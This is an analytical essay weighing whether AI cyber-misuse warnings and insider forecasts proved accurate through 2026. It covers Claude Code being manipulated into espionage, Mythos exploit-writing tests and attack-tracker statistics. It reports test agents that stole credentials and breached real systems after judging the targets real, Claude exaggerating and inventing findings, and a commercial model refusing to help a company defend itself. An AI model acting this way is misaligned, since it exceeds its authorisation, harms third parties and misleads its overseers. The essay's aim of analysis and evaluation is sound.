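Anthropic had noticed the spying campaign in mid-September 2025. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tricked the company's programming tool, Claude Code, into attacking about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor, classes the breaches as realized harm and reports that the model automated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic, people stepped in at only a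 handful of decision points in each attack.

Security researchers doubted this. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists press reports of their objections, including an Ars Technica article on the 90% figure. Some asked why hackers would get so much more out of Claude than everyone else. They also noted that most of the targets had kept the attackers out and that the attackers had relied on widely available tools. Anthropic had not published the technical traces other companies would have needed to look for the same intruders. One article in the database concluded that hackers, like most people using AI, were getting "mixed results" that fell well short of the industry's claims.

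Some of the critics' evidence came from Anthropic itself, which reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings during the campaign and sometimes made them up, so the hackers had to check its work.

The percentage is the weakest part of Anthropic's account because it depends on how one divides up the work. If an attack takes 1,000 small steps and a person does only ten, the model has done 99% of them, even if the person's ten include the most important choices, such as the target and what to steal. A company could therefore honestly report 90% even if skeptics are right that skilled people were in charge. The objections and Claude's mistakes cast little doubt on the harm, since real organizations were breached.

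### Claude Mythos Preview in tests

A hacker needs to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something forbidden. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". That was reassuring because defenders find and fix flaws.

A month later it no longer held. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported a test that used flaws Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, which its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partial control in another 29 attempts.

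*Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (Rathod, 2026) reports 250 attempts, so Mythos succeeded 72% of the time. The results for Mythos and Opus 4.6 are not directly comparable, because Mythos's attempts were formal trials and Opus 4.6's were informal. Almost all of the successes also relied on the same two flaws, although Mythos still beat every earlier model when the testers removed both.

Anthropic's most important qualification, given in a footnote, is that the test imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages but left out the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer. Most of these exploits would therefore not have been enough to take over a real user's machine. Mythos did separately write a browser exploit that combined four flaws and got through the sandbox, but the figure of 181 does not measure how often it could do this.

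A less famous result is better evidence of a jump because Anthropic gave each model the same test, with one try at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. It graded the results from 1 (a simple crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and no higher. Mythos reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

Anthropic also claimed that Mythos helps people without expertise. Some of its engineers who had no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Engineers at an AI company are not typical amateurs, though, and Anthropic did not describe a comparison group that worked without the model.

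Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unfixed and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports and promised to release the reports once the software's owners had had time to fix the flaws. A fingerprint proves that a company had a specific document on a given day, but not that the document is sound. This is a sensible way to make a secret claim checkable later, and labs could use it for other warnings whose details are dangerous.

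Some experts were unimpressed. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one who said the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and didn't know what part people had played in its successes.

Through a restricted release called Project Glasswing, Anthropic planned to let the owners of important software use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their code before anyone else had a model as good. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* later described adding more partners, many of them suppliers of software that other organizations depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Glasswing gave its partners a specific task to do during the delay, whereas OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 mainly to give people time to discuss the problem.

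### What outsiders accepted and doubted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when models' hacking ability was already rising fast. The improvement was clearest in simulated attacks with many stages. Mythos completed one of these in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it before.

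Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, brought together the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a major advance in writing exploits.

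The review also explains why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a big advance at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a company that suddenly spends far more on looking for flaws will find more of them with almost any decent tool. The startup AISLE said even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

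A test on curl, widely used and heavily checked software for transferring data, helps to distinguish Mythos's skill from the effect of spending more on running it. Other AI tools had already examined the code. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Because curl is only one program, and an unusually clean one, the result is stronger evidence that the earlier tools were good than that Mythos is limited. Mozilla, by contrast, rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers.

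Epoch AI concluded that Mythos' cyber capabilities "aren't just 'hype'". Anthropic had claimed a leap in two skills, and the public evidence supported one of them well. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose organization had put out an alarmed video on Mythos, was more hesitant. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he answered the title question with "I'm 50/50 on that."

The index also gives a rough date for Anthropic's prediction that others would soon catch up. If Mythos was seven months ahead in April 2026, an ordinary leading model should have matched it by about November, though Epoch AI's interval ranges from July 2026 to May 2027. Altman had already said in April that OpenAI was seeing "similar results to Anthropic", according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). So "it will not be long" was a reasonable forecast if Anthropic meant other leading labs.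 It is harder to estimate when criminals would catch up, because they may have to wait for a model without strong safeguards.

In May 2026 Google reported that it had stopped a criminal group from using an exploit that AI had helped write, for a flaw unknown to the software's makers. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) calls it the first known case of its kind. The group had planned to use the exploit on a large scale. It presumably had no access to Mythos, so a weaker model must have been enough.

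### Counting reports

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* points out that announcements like the one about Mythos have fueled speculation about what comes next. Reported attacks are a better guide to misuse than this speculation. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used, or probably used, AI.

| Year | Reported attacks | Of these, AI carried out some of the attack itself |
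|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 (45%) |

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter about security and AI, runs the tracker. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026), he says he built it over a few weeks to find out how much attackers were really using AI, and that he has certainly missed some attacks and got others wrong. His announcement gave a total of 286 attacks, and the tracker's page soon listed 289.

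Miessler grades each case by how strong the evidence is that the attackers used AI. A case is "confirmed" if the victim, the model's provider, a government or the main investigator says the attackers used AI and has direct evidence, such as the provider's records. It is "strong" if a credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from what the attackers left behind. It is "suspected" if the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's boast. There are 146 confirmed cases, 110 strong and 33 suspected.

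The grades do not measure how much the AI helped. A case can be "confirmed" when a hacker only used a chatbot to polish an email, and only "suspected" when AI did nearly everything. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers, so most depend on a single account.

Miessler warns on the site that he is counting what people noticed and wrote up. That differs enough from the number of actual attacks to make the totals misleading if taken at face value. All five cases from 2023 are scams with cloned voices or faces, so the rise from 5 to 177 is partly a comparison of fraud with hacking. The 2024 total includes the five state-linked groups that OpenAI and Microsoft named that February, so one announcement supplied nearly a fifth of the year's cases. Each operation also counts once, however many victims it has.

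Greater publicity alone could make the tracker's count rise steeply. If there were 2,700 AI-assisted attacks in both 2024 and 2025, and people detected and described 1% of them in the first year and 3% in the second, the tracker would show 27 and then 81, almost exactly the real entries. Something like this is plausible, because by 2025 AI companies were publishing regular reports on misuse and journalists were looking for cases. Unreported attacks could also have grown faster than reported ones, since someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no records with an AI company.

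Other counts have also risen, but at different rates. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) covers figures from CrowdStrike, a security company that sells protection against such attacks. CrowdStrike found that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in 2025, while Miessler's count tripled that year.

The last column of the table is more informative than the totals. The share of cases in which AI carried out part of the attack, rather than only assisting a hacker, rose from zero to 45%. If the only change were more reporting, both kinds of case should have grown at the same rate. The true share is probably lower than 45%, because security firms and reporters prefer to cover attacks that AI runs by itself, but that preference would have to be very strong to explain the whole increase.

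### Familiar attacks, done faster

*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malicious software, and only 6.5% had used it for the more complex task of moving around inside a network they had already entered. The share of users Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic devised the ratings and could study only users it caught, so some of the rise may reflect changes in whom it caught.

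THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarizes studies that security companies released around the Black Hat conference in August 2026. It reports that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous, but phishing, stolen passwords and badly configured systems remained central. Attackers needed less than half an hour to spread from the first machine they entered. *AI Cyberattacks* (Underhill, 2026) similarly describes hackers using AI to speed up break-ins, steal passwords and pick out valuable targets.

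One of the August studies supports the warnings about new flaws, although it was run by defenders. An automated system at Palo Alto Networks examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 flaws, nearly all previously unreported. It rated 39.7% of them, or about 5,600, as high or critical. An attacker with a similar system could have found many of the same flaws.

The cases reported in the summer after Mythos was announced in April look more ordinary than the wave of attacks through previously unknown flaws that readers of the announcement might have expected. In August, for example, Russian-speaking hackers used the coding assistant Cursor against at least seven companies, including a Belgian chemical firm, according to OECD's *Hackers Exploit SpaceX's Cursor AI to Breach Seven Companies* (2026). The hackers deceived the assistant into helping them and stole passwords.

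Ordinary methods do a lot of damage when they are cheap. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who, on September 25, set AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites and left them running unattended. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The AI cost about $5,000, or $50 per company breached.

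A skilled person could probably have broken into many of those sites by hand, but at $50 an hour, $5,000 buys only 100 hours of work, or five minutes per website. The agents made it affordable to try every site. Although the method is twenty years old, this is a real change for small companies that had relied on being too unimportant to attack.

The September attack also partly answers the skeptics of Anthropic's account of the spying campaign, who had doubted that AI could run attacks with so little human help. This time cybersecurity researchers discovered the operation, so the evidence didn't depend on a company describing its own model. The skeptics had also complained about low success rates. Only about one attempt in twelve succeeded in this attack, but a low rate matters less when attackers lose almost nothing by failing.

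Safeguards explain little here. The hacker used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek together with Anthropic's Claude Code. Forlini also reports a case in which safeguards hindered defense. When an autonomous agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company asked a commercial model for help, but the model refused. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

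In the summer of 2026, AI models also broke into real organizations without anyone intending them to, so these cases are not misuse. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) sensibly lists incidents in which agents acted without authorization separately from attacks by criminals, because combining the two would make both counts harder to interpret.

Anthropic disclosed the first of its cases on July 30. Anthropic and the security firm Irregular had been testing how well Claude Opus 4.7 could attack an invented company, whose web address turned out to belong to a real one. According to AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers*, the model took passwords and other credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. It continued after identifying the target as probably real.

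By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explained that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The assessment still judged the models' behavior misaligned, because they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

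Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. At the UK AI Security Institute, agents built on seven models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 test runs, according to the security site Rankiteo. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government system, read nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server, according to AI Incident Database's *information security*. OpenAI notified the government.

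The same database includes a case that is harder to classify. In May, malicious packages flooded RubyGems, a library of free software. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 packages. Researchers linked the flood to OpenAI agents. OpenAI confirmed that its platform had been involved but did not confirm that its agents had uploaded the packages. The case was misuse if a person directed the agents; otherwise it belongs with the test break-ins.

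None of the cyber warnings from 2023 to June 2026 described the danger that the models' own testers would become a source of break-ins, as they did. Altman, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Five Eyes agencies all wrote about what attackers might do with the models. Carlini and colleagues mentioned that they ran Mythos Preview in a container cut off from the internet, but they described this as a routine part of their method.

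80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, came closer than the labs to predicting what happened. In April 2026, more than three months before Anthropic's first disclosure, it said that a model like Mythos "could probably break out of whatever software box we try to put it in". It reasoned that the box is itself software and will have flaws that the model is unusually good at finding. The warning was partly right, since models did reach real systems from tests that were supposed to be closed. But in the four cases Anthropic disclosed, the models did not have to break out, because people had left the test environments open.

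People had warned about loss of control in general for much longer. Amodei told senators in 2023 that it was a long-term risk, which he defined as more than three years away. The first disclosures, three years and five days later, involved a few careless break-ins, not the loss of control over civilization that he had in mind. Still, they may help explain why by September 2026 he was talking about a timeline of months.

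### Were the warnings on time?

None of these speakers gave a probability, so Brier scores are again impossible. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Warning | Window | Highest level reached, and when | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, March 2023: people could use AI models for cyberattacks | None | Real harm, by 2025 | Can't be scored |
| OpenAI, December 2025: each new model could have "High" hacking ability | The next few models | Ability in tests, early 2026 | On time |
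| Anthropic, April 2026: abilities like those of Mythos will soon spread | "Not long" | Ability in tests, for other leading labs; no clear case of criminals with a model this good | Probably on time for labs, open for criminals |
| Five Eyes, June 2026: AI will transform attack and defense | "Months" | Real harm, September 2026 | On time for speed and cost, not shown for new kinds of attack |
| Amodei, September 2026: a swarm of agents could take over the internet | To September 2027 | None | Open |

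OpenAI's entry depends on the company's own judgment. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, without firm proof, as it had done with ChatGPT agent in biology. Epoch AI's index is better evidence because it shows OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 above an already steep trend.

The record on cyberattacks is stronger than those on elections and biology. Real harm followed the main warnings within months, and in the one clear admission of a timing error, in November 2025, Anthropic said it had underestimated how quickly the threat would develop. The later warnings were also easier to get right, because by December 2025 the labs were describing abilities that they could already measure, a few months before everyone else could. Forecasting a few months ahead takes much less skill than forecasting what biology models would do in three years, as Amodei tried to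 do in 2023.

Amodei's latest warning, of a swarm of agents taking over the internet, goes well beyond what anyone has measured. The September 2026 attack reached 1,200 websites and got into about 100 companies, but one person started it and paid for it. A swarm that took over the internet would have to spread without a paying operator and keep going while defenders tried to shut it down. Amodei would also have to define "taking over". If agents disable a large cloud provider for a day in the summer of 2027, his supporters will probably say he was right, and his critics will say that most of the internet kept working. The two sides could avoid that dispute by agreeing now on how many systems the agents must control, and for how long.

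## Whether insiders forecast better than outsiders

When Amodei warns that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, he has seen models and test results that his readers have not. Many people give more weight to lab staff's predicted dates for this reason. They assume that staff see models before the public does, that staff see test results the companies keep private, and that what staff learn helps them judge when harm will come. The first two assumptions are mostly true, but the third is much weaker, at least for misuse.

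### What inside knowledge covers

Lab staff see models before the public does, but often not long before. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced it six weeks later. It put Fable 5 on general sale in early June, so the public was about three and a half months behind the staff. This lead helps with forecasts a few months ahead, which may be why the recent warnings about hacking did well. It helps little with forecasts two or three years ahead, like Amodei's in 2023, because neither staff nor outsiders have seen the models that will exist by then.

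The best evidence on private test results comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In October 2026, its evaluators went inside Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so the company evidently holds valuable information that outsiders lack.

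But METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. This range is wide even though METR had seen the private data and was estimating current progress rather than forecasting.

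Staff can also misjudge what they see every day. When Anthropic surveyed its employees in April 2026, they estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding. METR had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study published that February. The comparison is rough, and METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Still, Lifland and colleagues think the employees probably overestimated, and Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of a twofold speed-up.

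Sarma and colleagues note that co-workers with similar training and the same evidence often disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. This suggests that insiders' private data doesn't point clearly to a date.

The third premise is the weakest because harm also depends on attackers, defenders and institutions. A lab can observe some attackers through their use of its products, which is how Anthropic found its five biology cases, but not those who run another company's open model. It also knows little about how well a given hospital protects its computers or how quickly a government will respond.

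Suppose that harm in a given year requires a capable model, someone able and willing to misuse it, and a defense that fails. An insider who has seen the next model puts the chance of a capable model at 90%, while an outsider says 60%. Neither knows whether the other two conditions each have a 10% or a 50% chance of being met. The insider's estimate of harm then runs from 0.9% to 22.5%, and the outsider's from 0.6% to 15%. Seeing the model raises the estimate by a factor of 1.5, but uncertainty about the other two conditions makes the top of each range 25 times the bottom.

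The labs' record fits this fairly well. Working on GPT-2 gave OpenAI no special knowledge of how campaigns get voters to believe a falsehood. The labs' warnings have been most accurate about hacking, where more of the work happens on a computer and a model can do it. Knowing the model is therefore more useful for forecasting.

### Forecasts on the same question

Predictions can show who forecasts better only if people are predicting the same things. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked several groups the same questions about AI and biology.

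The first study, published in 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. One question was when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent expected this after 2030.

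By April 2025, a few months after the survey, OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team of virologists, according to scores the institute obtained with the biosecurity group SecureBio. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%.

The outsiders therefore predicted a date more than five years too late for an ability that already existed or was about to. Amodei came closer when he said in July 2023 that AI might supply the missing expert knowledge in two to three years, as o3 reached this level after 21 months. The comparison isn't exact, because he described a risk without giving a probability and never mentioned this test. But it is probably the best single piece of evidence that insiders can forecast what knowledge models will be able to supply.

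Experts in the same study also estimated the risk of harm. Their median forecast for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI then did match them. Yet when the institute later surveyed a different group, which also included biosecurity experts and superforecasters, the median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Some of the second group may not have known about o3's result, and others may have decided that passing a written test mattered less than the first group had thought.

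The second group also predicted the outcome of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before the results were out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared the median guesses about how many novices would finish the three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
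| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. When Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, the 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists among them.

The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate what novices could do without AI. They thought almost a third could do the work with only the internet. Their median guesses imply that chatbots would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that chatbots would double it. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. AI researchers could easily make the same mistake about how readily a stranger will put their model to use.

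The groups are small and the differences between them are not statistically significant, so the study does not prove that forecasting skill beats expertise, but subject expertise gave no obvious advantage. The outsiders expected good test scores too late in the first study and practical help too early in this one. Someone who inferred danger directly from test scores, as a lab is tempted to do, would have avoided the first error but might well have made the second.

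Neither study scored lab staff as a group. No published study appears to score lab staff, subject experts and practiced forecasters side by side on misuse. The closest is a monthly survey called LEAP, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It puts the same questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters, and recent rounds have covered security. If the institute reports accuracy by group as the questions resolve, the results could show whether people who work in the industry forecast better.

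Labs could also make forecasts on questions that others have already answered. After learning the trial's result, Parry's respondents predicted that 7% of novices with chatbots would finish the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A lab that expects a different result with its 2026 models could publish its own forecast.

### Former insiders who gave dates

Some people who left the labs have made unusually specific predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, has the longest record. His first well-known forecast, the August 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, was a year-by-year story of the period up to 2026.

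He foresaw much of the technology. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he and his interviewer go through the essay year by year. He had expected chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, groups of models that check each other's work, and AI assistants in 2026. He also expected the American restrictions on selling chips to China, but two years later than they came. His guess of hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 was too low.

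His main prediction about misuse went wrong. The essay described a flood of AI propaganda from 2024, with political camps retreating into separate online worlds by 2026. "I think I basically missed this," he told Collier. He said his usual explanation was that governments, companies and campaigns had been slower than he feared to use the technology for bad purposes, though he was no longer sure of it. He also thinks a large effect could have gone unnoticed, because the people who run bot farms don't publish papers. If his usual explanation is right, he misjudged what other people would do with a technology he understood well, which is where the third premise is weak.

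*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), an outside grading, found the same split, with technical predictions generally better than those about society. It judged 19 of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 completely correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 wrong. (Its table gives 8 and 6 for the last two, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so these counts are rough.

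Kokotajlo wrote this essay before he joined OpenAI in 2022. He told Collier that he had worked out the obvious next steps from existing technology and had been lucky with some of the years. The essay, his most impressive forecast, is therefore evidence that a careful outsider can predict AI progress well.

Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI by the time he and his coauthors wrote his next forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027, and it lists "experience at OpenAI" among its sources. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was even, were somewhat later. Readers often missed this distinction.

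In February 2026, two of the scenario's authors graded its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on one programming test by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly beat their forecast. By August they put the overall pace at 70 to 90%. They judged the mid-2026 section "more of a miss", mainly because they had expected China to merge its AI projects and there was no sign of it.

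Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland also revised their dates during 2026, including those for the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading lab would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the medians moved again, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's range was wide, with a 10% chance of June 2027 or earlier and a 10% chance of later than October 2070.

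Then METR published its findings from inside Anthropic. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. They all now expect an AI that can replace a lab's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028.

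This episode includes a rare numerical forecast. Less than three months earlier, a model using Kokotajlo's assumptions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. If the new estimate is right, that forecast's Brier score is above 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. One bad score is weak evidence about Kokotajlo's skill, and his forecasts were the most aggressive in the group and therefore the least wrong. But it is strong evidence for the second premise, because data from inside one company overturned the forecasts of people who follow AI progress for a living, including one who had left a lab only two years before.

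In April, the AI Futures Project noted that some current lab researchers it respected expected automated research sooner than it did. It gave their view little weight because many other researchers expected automated research later. By November, the project's forecasts had moved a long way toward the earlier dates, which is some evidence that those researchers forecast well. But automated research has not arrived yet, and the researchers who expected it later may still be right.

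The other famous forecast came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. His 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, predicted AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027, along with a race between the United States and China. Harris (2026), in *How did Leo do*, had Claude check the essay's claims in March 2026. The clearest miss was the prediction that AI revenue would reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The best figure at the time of the check was $60 billion. One reader reasonably objected that this was not so bad, since the prediction was off by less than a factor of two with months to go.

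A later scorecard named after the essay, *Situational Awareness* (2026), counted three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two unresolved and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The best of them were only three to six months behind the leading closed models. This prediction may be the essay's most important one for misuse, because safeguards on closed models achieve less when open models are close behind. AI helped write this scorecard too, so both sets of grades deserve some caution.

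| Prediction | Subject | Window | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021: chatbots, then agents and assistants | Capability | 2022 to 2026 | Largely on time |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: a flood of AI propaganda | Misuse | 2024 to 2026 | Mostly missed, by his own account |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: AGI | Capability | 2027 | Open |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: open-source models fade | Capability, with consequences for misuse | None clear | Wrong |
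| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025: AI automates AI research | Capability | 2027 as the likeliest year | Open; 70 to 90% of the predicted pace in August 2026, with research speed-up ahead by November |

Aschenbrenner also worried that China would steal the labs' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One reader of Harris's evaluation saw no sign of such a theft, but another doubted that the public would know about it yet. Someone who steals weights has reason to keep the theft secret, so this prediction could have come true without outsiders being able to tell.

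### A letter and two resignations

Other insiders became well known for warnings that contained far fewer checkable claims. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six stayed anonymous, while Kokotajlo and the others signed by name. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks that the public does not, and have little obligation to share it.

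The letter lists manipulation, misinformation, entrenched inequality and loss of control among the risks. It attaches no date or probability to any of them, so it can't be scored as a forecast, and the signatories didn't intend it as one. In most of the letter, they ask the companies to drop contracts that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public when other channels fail. They were asking for the conditions under which insiders could give better warnings, and they relied on the first two premises but didn't need the third.

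Jacob Coxon reached far more people when he announced in seven social media posts on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned from Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put his audience at 100 million two days after the posts, and by September 13 it was 169 million.

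The most quoted lines contain almost nothing that could later be checked. "Gambling with our lives" has no date and no odds. His claim that both companies were racing toward AI that improves itself is partly checkable, because it describes the present. It gets some support from METR's guess two months later that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But the claim is about loss of control and doesn't predict when criminals or terrorists will do more damage.

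Coxon's former colleagues largely didn't dispute his account. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. If so, the resignation shows how strongly Coxon felt about what the company should do, but not that he knew something his bosses didn't.

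Joe Benton, who had worked on a safety team at Anthropic, explained his departure on September 11, writing that he had left "to hold AI companies accountable" and that humanity "may not survive this transition". None of the passages in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) contains a date or describes a kind of misuse. His most useful statement is evidence about motives inside the labs. He says many of his colleagues feel trapped between leaving the work to less careful people and taking part in enormous harm.

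The most checkable warning that week came from Amodei, who was still at Anthropic. On September 12 he published his claim about a swarm of agents, which had a window of 6 to 12 months. He also promised to give outside evaluators a desk, a badge and a laptop at Anthropic, and Altman quickly committed OpenAI to something similar. If those evaluators can publish what they find, the labs' advantage in knowledge will shrink, though Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest it won't disappear.

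### Why shared worry doesn't make the dates right

People who trust the insiders often point out that many outsiders are just as worried. The best evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and that 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, argues that companies therefore can't have invented the alarm.

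Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers known as the godfathers of AI, who both warn of catastrophe. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, which counts against the idea that owning an AI company makes people sound alarmed. Alexander calls Hinton unaffiliated, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger.

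This is a good argument against the claim that companies made up the fear to sell products. It is weaker as a comparison of insiders with outsiders, because Alexander gives no matching survey of lab staff. The nearest figure is Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. The typical academic in the survey gave about the same probability of extinction, but people who agree on the probability can still disagree by half a century about the timing.

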